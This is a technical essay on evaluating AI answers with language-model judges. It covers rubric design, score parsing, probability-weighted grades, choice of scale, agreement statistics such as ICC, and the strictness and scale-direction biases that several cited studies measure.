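Even if a rubric describes every grade, some answers may not fit any of them. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes each grade on a scale from 0 to 4. Answers with minor omissions get a 3, and answers with inaccuracies get a 2. The Altman answer has a major omission and no inaccuracies, so it fits neither description. Trying a new rubric on ten or twenty real answers, including incomplete ones, is a quick way to find such gaps.

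### Reasoning before or after the grade

A language model writes its reply from left to right, so written reasoning can influence the grade only if it comes first. Tonic Validate's prompt rules out any reasoning in the reply. LlamaIndex's prompt puts the score on the first line and the reasoning below it, so the judge explains a grade it has already given. The explanation may still help a person who checks the grade, but it may not be the reason the judge chose that grade. Dado and colleagues have the judge explain briefly and then give the score.

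The order matters less with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they start the visible reply. A reasoning model used as a judge can reason first even if it is told to reply with only a number.

Prometheus 2, an openly available model from 2024 trained specifically to grade by a rubric, also gives its feedback first. LlamaIndex published prompts for it that contain the instruction, the response and a scoring rubric, and that require detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric before the verdict. Specialised judges like it were attractive when general models that could run on a company's own computers were poor at following a rubric.

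The toolkits now mostly use general models as judges. DeepEval's default is GPT-5.4. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, Google's recommended starting metric makes six calls to Gemini 3, writes criteria for each prompt instead of using a fixed rubric, and reports the share of them that the response meets. A response that meets six of eight criteria gets 0.75. This avoids having to describe a 3 and a 4, but the criteria can be wrong, and two systems are comparable only if the judge applies the same criteria to both. Google lets developers supply existing criteria, so the judge can use the same ones for both systems.

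### Reading the number

The judge replies in text, so the program has to extract the grade. The code in *Building Evaluation from Scratch* splits the reply at the first line break and converts the first line to a number. If the judge writes "Score: 4", the conversion fails and the program stops. It also stops if the judge writes "4" with no reasoning, because there is no line break to split at. A grade of 45 would count as a pass because the code doesn't check the range.

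Packaged toolkits handle bad replies more gracefully, but in different ways. When LlamaIndex's standard evaluator can't find a score, it records no score and no pass-or-fail result. Tonic Validate also leaves the score empty after an error, unless the developer has set an option to stop the run. Council, which grades similarity from 0 to 100, treats a number outside that range as an error and has a retry count of three.

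Missing grades can change an average without anybody noticing. Suppose a judge model gives eight answers a 4 and returns no usable grade for two more. The mean is 4.0 if the program leaves those two out and 3.2 if it counts them as zeros. Either mean can be misleading, because the failures are unlikely to be random. For example, grading is more likely to fail on an answer that contains a table or its own instructions than on a plain sentence. The best approach is to retry, then report how many grades are still missing and have a person grade those answers.

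Snorkel AI's *Parsing isn't neutral* (2025) reports that the choice between strict and flexible rules for reading a model's replies can dramatically change its measured accuracy. A fixed output format such as JSON, which labels each part of the reply, makes the score easier to find. But Snorkel AI warns that a required format can also limit the model's reasoning, so it is safer to let the model write free text before the score, as Dado and colleagues do.

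### Weighting grades by their probability

A whole-number grade hides how close the judge was to choosing another one. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each possible token, and some services make these probabilities available. *G-Eval* (2023), the paper after which DeepEval named its metric, uses them to calculate a finer score. First, the model turns a short description of the task and criteria into detailed evaluation steps. It then applies those steps to the text, and the final score is the average of all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

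weighted grade = sum over all grades of (grade × probability of that grade)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for grade 3, 0.6 for grade 4 and 0.3 for grade 5. Then the weighted grade is

3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2

If a second answer instead has probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for grades 3, 4 and 5, its weighted grade is 3.8. The most likely grade is 4 for both answers, so they would usually tie if graded in whole numbers.

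The probabilities of the grades may add up to less than 1, because the judge might also start its reply with a word. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides each probability by the total for all the grades. If a fifth of the probability is on words, the three grades above have probabilities of 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24. Dividing by their total, 0.8, gives 4.2 again. Without the division, the result is 3.36, which is lower only because some of the probability is on words. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which had GPT-4o grade responses from 0 to 100, prints the formula without the division, which is harmless only if nearly all the probability is on numbers.

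The guide then divides the score by the highest grade to get a value of at most 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, this turns 4.2 into 0.84, but it turns the lowest grade into 0.2 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 first and then dividing by 4 turns 4.2 into 0.80 and uses the full range from 0 to 1.

A weighted grade can also hide uncertainty. The grade is 4.0 whether the judge puts all its probability on 4 or splits it evenly between 3 and 5. An even split may mean that the reference is ambiguous, so the probabilities are worth keeping along with the average.

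The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighting as an optional part of G-Eval because it requires access to token probabilities. The software company Pydantic has a version, also called G-Eval, that returns reasoning and a whole number, so it cannot produce a score such as 4.2.

With reasoning models, the probabilities can mislead even when they are available. The reasoning has often settled on a grade before the judge writes it, so that grade may have a probability close to 1. This probability depends on that particular line of reasoning, and another run might reason differently and give another grade an equally high probability. Multi-digit grades can also be ambiguous if a model writes digits as separate tokens, because a "1" on a scale from 0 to 10 could be a 1 or the start of a 10.

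The alternative is to run the judge several times and average the grades. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* estimates the probabilities from 20 runs at a temperature of 1, which lets the model's choices vary. If the true probabilities are those in the first example, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.13. This is small enough to detect a large difference between two answers, but not the difference between 4.2 and 4.1, and the method takes 20 times as much computation as a single grade. Repeated runs also include the variation in the judge's reasoning from one run to the next, which the probability of the final token doesn't.

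### Do better prompts agree more with people?

The case for these techniques is stronger for consistency than for accuracy. According to DeepEval's documentation, the tool generates new evaluation steps on every run if a developer supplies only a short criterion, so the scores change. The documentation recommends inspecting one set of steps and then fixing them, and adding a rubric if scores still vary or cluster in the middle. This is sound advice, because otherwise two versions of a system may be graded under different instructions. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. A judge that gives the Altman answer a 4 on every run is wrong by the STS anchors.

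The main evidence that G-Eval agrees with people is its original comparison, in which its scores correlated much more strongly with human ratings than those of earlier methods did. According to the guide, part of the gain over direct prompting comes from the probability weighting. Most of the methods G-Eval beat, such as ROUGE and BERTScore, are weak competitors, and its best-known results are for rating summaries. Comparing an answer with a reference is a different task, so G-Eval's advantage over other methods may not be the same size.

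The effect of a reference answer probably depends on the question. It lets a judge catch an error about a company's internal rules, which no general model could have learned. But a judge, like a formula, can mark down a correct answer that differs from the only reference, so Dado and colleagues list several accepted answers and tell the judge to treat them as equally valid. Prompts also commonly include examples of graded answers, and Snowflake makes them a standard part of the prompts in its toolkit TruLens. Examples can show a judge where the boundary between two grades lies, but a single example, like LlamaIndex's 4.0 for a wordy answer, may make one grade or one fault too prominent.

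Small differences in meaning are hard to grade even with clear anchors. In the 2017 STS competition, the best program's scores for ordinary Spanish and English sentence pairs had a correlation of 0.83 with human grades. For pairs made of a sentence and its translation, the best correlation was only 0.34. Most of the translations were good, with an average grade of 4.0, so the programs had to detect small differences. The human grades were also less reliable, because only one person graded each translation pair, while the other grades were averages from five people. Current judges are far better than those programs, but the answers of a good retrieval-augmented system are also bunched near the top of the scale. A prompt whose grades agree well with people's on a mixture of good and terrible answers may produce grades that agree much less when most of the answers are good.

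An evaluator can test a change to the judge's prompt by having people grade a sample of real answers, then running the judge on the same sample with the old prompt and the new one. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the old prompt matches the human grade on 80 of 100 answers and the new one on 84, with only the new prompt right on seven answers and only the old prompt right on three. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. If the evaluator tried many wordings on those 100 answers and kept the best, its score on them will be too high, so the final check needs answers that were not used to choose the prompt.

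## Does a 0-to-5 scale agree with people better than other scales?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges agreed with people slightly more on a 0-to-5 scale than on 0-to-10 or 0-to-100 scales. The advantage is too small to be sure of. On sentence similarity, the task most like comparing an answer with a reference, the 0-to-100 scale did better. A 0-to-5 scale is reasonable, but the choice of judge matters more.

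### Three scales and 150 items

Twelve graduate students and six language models graded the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks:

- STS-B: how similar two sentences are
- ToxiGen: how toxic a text is
- MoralChoice: how sound a decision in a moral dilemma is
- TruthfulQA: how truthful an answer is
- SummEval: how good a summary is
- MT-Bench: how good a chatbot's replies are

Every rater graded every item on all three scales and could use fractions on each. The students used each scale in a separate session, roughly a week or more apart, and saw the items in a new random order each time. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mistral 7B, all with reasoning modes off.

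For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' grades and the judges' grades, then measured how closely the two averages agreed.

### The intraclass correlation

An ordinary correlation can't detect a judge that is always one grade too generous, because it measures only whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement also penalises a constant difference:

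ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k / n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

Here n is the number of items and k is the number of raters (two when comparing the human average with the judges' average). MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. MS_items is k times the variance of the items' average grades, MS_raters is n times the variance of the raters' average grades, and MS_error measures the variation left after accounting for differences between items and between raters. The ICC is 1 when the raters give each item the same grade.

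The second measure, normalised mean absolute error (nMAE), is the average distance between the two grades as a share of the scale:

nMAE = average of |judges' grade − human grade| / (highest possible grade − lowest possible grade)

The table applies both measures to four answers on a 0-to-5 scale.

| Case | Human grades | Judge's grades | MS_items | MS_raters | MS_error | ICC | nMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
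| Varied answers, judge always 1 too high | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 6.67 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Varied answers, judge 1 too high or too low | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 4, 3 | 6.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Similar answers, judge always 1 too high | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In all three cases, the judge is wrong by exactly one grade on every answer. The ICC is much lower in the last case only because the answers are more alike, so an error of one grade is large compared with the differences between them. The ICC therefore depends on the test set as well as the judge, and a judge that never gives the right grade can still have an ICC of 0.87.

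### What the pooled figure hides

The first three columns of figures below give the ICC between the students' average and the judges' average. The last two show agreement among the judges and among the students on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | Among judges | Among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.944 | 0.957 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.978 |
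| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0.949 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.930 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.820 | 0.881 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.899 |

The 0-to-5 scale had the highest ICC overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It also had the lowest pooled nMAE, 0.111 against 0.122 for 0 to 10 and 0.115 for 0 to 100. On a 0-to-5 scale, these errors equal 0.56, 0.61 and 0.58 of a grade, so the best and worst scales differ by about 0.05 of a grade.

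For answer similarity, the STS-B row is the most relevant, and the 0-to-100 scale had the higher ICC and the lower error there (0.087 against 0.102). Even STS-B is an imperfect substitute, because its instructions told raters to consider sentence structure and shared vocabulary as well as meaning, so a good paraphrase could lose points. In one pair, the first sentence says that Governor Gray Davis estimated yesterday that the fires could cost nearly $2 billion, and the second says only that state officials estimated the cost at nearly $2 billion. The students' grades averaged 2.83 and the judges' averaged 4.00. A judge that deducts so little for missing details would grade incomplete answers too high.

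The pooled ICC of 0.853 is well above the average of the six separate values (0.72) because pooling adds the differences between kinds of item. If most toxicity items get low grades and most chatbot replies get high ones, raters who agree on that difference will have a fairly high ICC even if they can't tell a good reply from a better one. Conversely, MT-Bench has the lowest ICC of the six benchmarks on the 0-to-5 scale but also the smallest error (0.085), probably because its replies were similar in quality.

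Pooling also hides disagreement among the judges. Their overall ICC of 0.944 looks excellent, but it was only 0.573 on summaries, where the students reached 0.930. These figures are for the average of a whole panel, which is more reliable than one rater's grades. The ICC for one rater is

single-rater ICC = panel ICC / (k − (k − 1) × panel ICC)

With six judges, this gives 0.84 for a single judge on sentence pairs and 0.18 on summaries. A single student would have about 0.53 on the same summaries. Most evaluators use one judge, so the single-rater figures are closer to what they would get.

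### Is the advantage of 0 to 5 real?

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Using a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.89 for the pooled 0.853, and about 0.80 to 0.96 for the 0.905 on STS-B, which is based on only 25 items. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the raters graded the same items on each scale. Still, 150 items are probably too few to show whether the 0.013 gap between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales is real.

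The study also reran two judges at four temperatures, from 0.1 to 1. The 0-to-5 scale had the highest ICC in five of the eight runs and tied for first in another, which is some evidence that it is slightly better. But Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures, a wider range than the pooled gap between the best and worst scales.

The poor result for 0 to 10 may come from the students. The six men's agreement with one another fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the six women's barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. The judges agreed among themselves slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other two scales. With so few people, one or two men who graded unusually in that session could account for much of the difference.

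Because the study allowed fractions, it didn't test whether six grades are better than eleven or 101. A rater who can give 3.7 out of 5 can make the same distinctions as one who can give 74 out of 100. The results are therefore about the range of the scale, and may not apply to Tonic Validate's judge, which usually gives whole grades.

None of the six tasks included retrieved passages or a reference answer, so the raters had to rely on their own knowledge for TruthfulQA. When an answer named the author of an obscure quotation, the students gave it 3.07 on average and the judges gave it 0. A reference would have given both groups something to check the answer against, so the low agreement on TruthfulQA may not carry over to a test with references.

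The choice of judge affected agreement more than the scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.816 with the students and Mistral 7B had 0.596. Changing the scale altered GPT-4o's ICC by at most 0.056. All six judges are now old, and newer ones may respond to scales differently.

### Longer, shorter and shifted scales

If only the number of grades mattered, renumbering the same five grades would not affect agreement with people. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by having small models grade the coherence of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' grades and human grades.

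| Five grades numbered | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.384 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.309 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.257 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.426 |

Fujinuma reports bootstrap intervals, and the largest of these differences are well outside them. The best numbering for one model was a poor one for the other, partly because each model favoured particular numbers regardless of the summary's quality.

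Grades from a newer judge also change with the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on 13 ranges and converted the grades to percentages. Replacing the 0-to-5 scale with a 0-to-10 or 0-to-100 scale changed about one grade in ten by more than 10 percentage points. Across all the ranges, changes this large were more common on tasks that required discretion, such as judging writing (19.9%), than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%). Comparing a one-fact answer with a reference is more like the checkable tasks, while comparing two paragraphs is more like the tasks that require discretion.

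Some of those changes would probably have occurred without a new scale. The paper uses the odd range from 0.74 to 1.48 in two experiments. On one benchmark, 28.8% of grades changed in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second. The comparison also had no human grades, so it can't be used to tell which scale is most accurate.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on more than 1,000 sentences that people had rated from 1 to 7 for sentiment or toxicity. When the models' scores were converted to the 1-to-7 scale, their average error against the human ratings was 0.44 points for the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and 0.55 for the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3).

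Much of that difference comes from the scale with negative numbers. Judges using it rated toxicity too high, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" when it was supposed to be the middle of the scale. Excluding that scale, changing the range altered the average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points. The length of a scale therefore seems to matter little for current judges if its numbers suit the quality it measures, as they do on a similarity scale that starts at 0 for "not similar".

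The best judge on one scale may not be the best on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. Anyone who compares a judge's scores with people's on a 0-to-5 scale and then switches to percentages needs to repeat the comparison.

Research on human raters hasn't found an ideal scale length either. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews that work and cites studies in which extra grades made ratings more consistent and others in which very fine scales made them less so. Neither whole-number nor continuous scales were reliably better. The numbers themselves also affect how people rate. In a 1991 survey experiment, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10 with the same verbal labels. They took the negative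 numbers to mean the opposite of the quality being rated, whereas 0 on the 0-to-10 scale would have meant its absence.

Jo and colleagues' own tests of five current models suggest that the best number of grades depends on the human labels. People had rated sentiment from −4 to 4, and the models' grades correlated least with those ratings on whole-number scales with only three grades (0.87 to 0.90, against up to 0.95 on other scales). For political leaning, which was labelled left, centre or right, three grades worked best, and the average F1 score fell from 0.58 with three grades to 0.48 with 21. Detailed rubrics did not make the models' grades more stable from one scale to another.

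Counting exact matches can also make short scales look better than they are. *PersistBench* (2026) had three judges grade 30 samples and chose a five-point rubric partly because all three gave the same grade 40% of the time, compared with 13% for ten points. But judges who picked grades at random would all match 4% of the time with five grades and 1% with ten. The gap was much smaller when measured by the spread of the grades relative to the scale (0.073 for five points and 0.088 for ten). These figures also measure agreement among judges, which can be high even when they all differ from people.

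### Yes-or-no verdicts

A simpler alternative is to have the judge decide only whether an answer is correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this on 600 difficult questions, giving each judge the question, a reference answer and another model's answer. The ten judge models, each tested with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, were right 96.5% of the time on average.

The 96.5% accuracy is probably too high, because the judges helped to create the labels used to score them. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on an item, their verdict became its label, and the researchers labeled only the other 47 items. All the combinations agreed on 429 items, so no judge could be wrong on those. The roughly 21 errors were therefore all among the remaining 171 items, an error rate of about 12%. On the 47 hardest items, changing only the model reversed the verdict 36.5% of the time.

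The judge's strictness also varied with the prompt. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of its errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, although overall accuracy was nearly the same. Two judges with equal accuracy can therefore give the same system different pass rates.

Yes-or-no verdicts may look more stable than grades partly because they record less detail. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how judges react when a prompt is reworded, points out that a judge can become less confident in a "yes" without changing its verdict, whereas the same shift on a five-point scale might turn a 4 into a 3. Counting grades of 4 and 5 as a pass and the rest as a fail removed 59% of the effect of rewording.

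Lee, Hong and Thorne found the opposite with older models in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024). They sampled five evaluations of each item, and most models were less consistent when answering yes or no than when scoring from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Part of the conflict may arise because their measure corrects for chance agreement, which is higher with only two options. Four of the five models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

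Partly correct answers are a more basic problem. Suppose one system always gives half of the expected content, like the Altman answer, and another gives complete answers to half the questions and wrong answers to the rest. A strict judge passes 0% of the first system's answers and a lenient judge passes 100%, but both pass 50% of the second's. The ranking depends on the judge because the word "correct" doesn't settle whether half an answer should pass. A graded scale would at least show that the two systems fail in different ways.

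Right-or-wrong verdicts suit questions whose answers can't be partly right. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the answering model in a retrieval-augmented system, reports its judge's scores as accuracy. Many of its questions test whether the model declines to answer when the passages lack the evidence, which can usually be judged yes or no.

An evaluator can turn grades into verdicts by choosing a pass mark, but the obvious pass mark may be wrong. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade 232 conference papers from 1 to 10, with 6 or more as a pass. Its grades had a moderate rank correlation of 0.42 with the reviewers' scores, but nearly all its grades were between 6 and 8, so it failed only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6. Its verdicts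 were right 42% of the time, while failing every paper would have been right 60% of the time. LlamaIndex's pass mark of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 could cause the same problem with a judge that tends to give high grades. The best basis for choosing a pass mark is a sample of answers with human verdicts.

### Answers that deserve more than one grade

All these comparisons assume that each item has one correct human grade, but for some items, such as the Altman answer, careful people could defend either a 3 or a 4.

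In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced choice, where a rater must select one option, from response sets, where the rater selects every reasonable option. Forced choice loses information about items with more than one reasonable option, and people and models may choose among those options differently.

This can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 3 and 4 are both defensible grades for each of ten answers, but people who have to choose one always choose 3. Judge A gives every answer a 4. Judge B gives seven answers a 3 and the other three a 1.

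| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the grade people chose | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gives a grade people consider reasonable | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets, though the typical difference may be much smaller.

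Averaging people's grades, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. If half the students choose 1 and half choose 5, a judge that gives a 3 matches the average but is two points away from every student's grade.

A clearer rubric can remove some ambiguity, for instance by stating whether a true but incomplete answer can get a 4. Where doubt remains, human assessors can mark every grade they would accept. The evaluator then has to report how many grades they accepted, because if people accept three of the six grades on a 0-to-5 scale, a judge that picks whole grades at random will pick an accepted one half the time.

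## Which errors do language models make when they grade?

Random error occurs when a language model gives the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Systematic error occurs when its grades are consistently off in the same direction, for instance when it grades nearly every answer too high. Averaging over many answers or runs removes most of the random error but none of the systematic error. Current models grade fairly consistently from run to run, so systematic errors are usually the larger problem.

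### How often a judge repeats its own grade

In *ListQA*, gpt-oss-120b scored 9,045 list answers from each of three systems five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score on all five runs, and no system's average moved by more than 0.0017.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical grades, partly because providers that host the same model may run it differently. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports five runs at temperature 0 on 1,151 physics questions. Without a model solution in the prompt, 89.4% of the answers got the same grade every time, and most of the others varied by a single point. The figure was 93.4% with a correct solution in the prompt and 89.5% with a false one. A correct solution therefore seems to reduce random error a little.

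The measurement closest to retrieval-augmented question answering comes from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times on metrics such as faithfulness and factual correctness. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

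Judges are less consistent when the task leaves more room for opinion. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several runs and ordered grades. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.79 when the models checked summaries against their source articles, and between 0.27 and 0.56 when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Newer judges are more consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 judges at temperature 0 and found an average consistency of 0.94 on the same chatbot benchmark and 0.91 on a harder one.

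Raising the judge model's temperature can add a lot of random error to its grades. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's average scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, but the responses came from three widely separated levels, so ranking them was easy. A standard deviation of 0.59 matters little for a test set's average score, because the average over 100 answers would vary by only about 0.59 / √100, or 0.06 points.

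An evaluator can reduce random error by setting the temperature to 0 or by combining several runs. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tested both on the summary-checking task, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run, while setting the temperature to 0 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. At temperature 0, a judge gives its most likely verdict every time, even when it is wrong. Combining several runs is therefore better for individual grades that matter, such as those near a pass mark.

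### Strict and lenient judges

Running a judge more times doesn't correct it if it is consistently too strict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, then split the variance in the scores by source.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between exam questions | 14,552 | 60.2% |
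| Some judges stricter than others | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges stricter on particular exam questions | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay differently | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The last four rows add up to 9,641, so a single score typically differs from what an average judge would give by √9,641, or 98 points. Averaging ten runs divides only the last row by ten, which lowers the total to about 7,952 and the typical difference to 89 points. On a 0-to-5 scale, ten times the computation would reduce the error from 0.49 to 0.45 of a grade.

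The strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, which is just over one grade on a 0-to-5 scale. This difference isn't visible in the correlations with human scores, which were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

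Whether judges grade too strictly or too generously evidently depends on the task. Eleven of the 12 judges were stricter than the human reference on the Portuguese essays, but judges are mostly too generous when they label passages. Essays have no reference answer, and judges may differ less when they have one.

Changing the version of a judge model can shift every score. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points on average, which a developer could easily mistake for a decline in the system being tested. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of five such shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest required about 100 essays. An evaluator can correct statistically for a judge's strictness using a sample of human grades, but has to repeat the correction for each version.

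### Turning the scale upside down

The numbers in a rubric are only labels. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict whether 5 or 1 stands for "excellent". In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks:

- SummEval: 1,600 summaries, graded from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source and relevance
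- BiGGen-Bench: 2,780 responses, each with its own rubric from 1 to 5
- MT-Bench: 960 chatbot replies, graded from 1 to 10
- JudgeBench: 620 pairs of responses, one of them objectively correct
- RewardBench: 800 pairs of responses that test helpfulness and safety

The judges graded the two responses in a pair separately. Each judge graded everything three times at temperature 0, twice on the normal scale and once on a reversed scale, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The researchers then converted the reversed grades back:

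converted grade = lowest grade + highest grade − reversed grade

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed grade of 2 becomes a 4. If the converted grade differs from the normal one, the direction of the scale may have influenced the judge, but the judge may also have changed its grade for no particular reason, as it sometimes does on an identical prompt. The study therefore subtracts ordinary repeat disagreement:

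excess disagreement = (share of identical grades in the two normal runs) − (share of identical grades in a normal run and the converted reversed run)

On SummEval, reversing the scale lowered Gemma 4 31B's agreement with its own grades by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4. Gemma repeated its own grade 97.7% of the time on the normal scale and gave the same grade 80.8% of the time after reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Without subtracting, the two judges would look equally robust because their agreement after reversal is so similar.

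| Excess disagreement | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
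| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Disagreement exceeded the baseline in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 30 combinations, the excess was above 0.02, the level the researchers treat as large enough to matter, and in 25 of those the confidence interval was also entirely above zero. On SummEval, the excess ranged from 0.027 to 0.249. The columns aren't comparable, because exact agreement is harder to reach on MT-Bench's ten grades than on five. The larger Qwen model had a greater excess than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

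Extra randomness explains little of the reversed scale's effect, at least for GPT-4o mini. In repeat runs on a sample of SummEval, this judge gave the same grade 90% of the time on the normal scale and 87% of the time on the reversed one, but its grades on the two scales agreed only 65% of the time.

The excess doesn't show which scale gives better grades. When the researchers averaged two runs on the same scale, Gemma's reversed grades matched the RewardBench labels about 2.7 percentage points more often than its normal ones. On SummEval, its normal grades agreed slightly more with people's grades.

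On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when checking a summary's consistency with its source. This is encouraging for retrieval-augmented systems, because the task is much like scoring faithfulness. The six were more affected when grading coherence and relevance, which require a more general impression. The seventh judge, GPT-5.4, had its largest excess (0.087) on consistency. Giving the judge a reference answer does not remove the problem. GPT-4o mini still had an excess of 0.242 on BiGGen-Bench, where every prompt contained a top-grade reference.

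Reversing the scale had a much smaller effect on the rankings of whole systems. On SummEval, Kendall's tau between the normal and reversed rankings was at most 0.085 lower than between two normal runs, and for three judges it was slightly higher.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose grading in both directions and averaging the results. Compared with a single normal run, this raised item-level agreement with human grades in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040 in Kendall's tau, and lowered it by 0.002 in the other. On the three remaining benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by at most 3.3 percentage points.

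But averaging any two runs can reduce random error, so the fair comparison is with two runs in the same direction. The paper's appendix reports this comparison for the four open models on all five benchmarks. Combining a normal run with a reversed one did not clearly beat both same-direction pairs in any of those 20 settings. Most of the gain seems to come from having a second run, regardless of its direction. Reversing the scale is more useful as a test for choosing a judge than as a routine way of grading.

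### Grades in the middle and favourite numbers

Judges often avoid the ends of a scale. The clearest measurement on a 0-to-5 scale comes from medicine and uses images instead of text. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 597 clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings for each human grade. GPT-5 was within one grade of the human score 92% of the time, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had graded 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans had graded 5.

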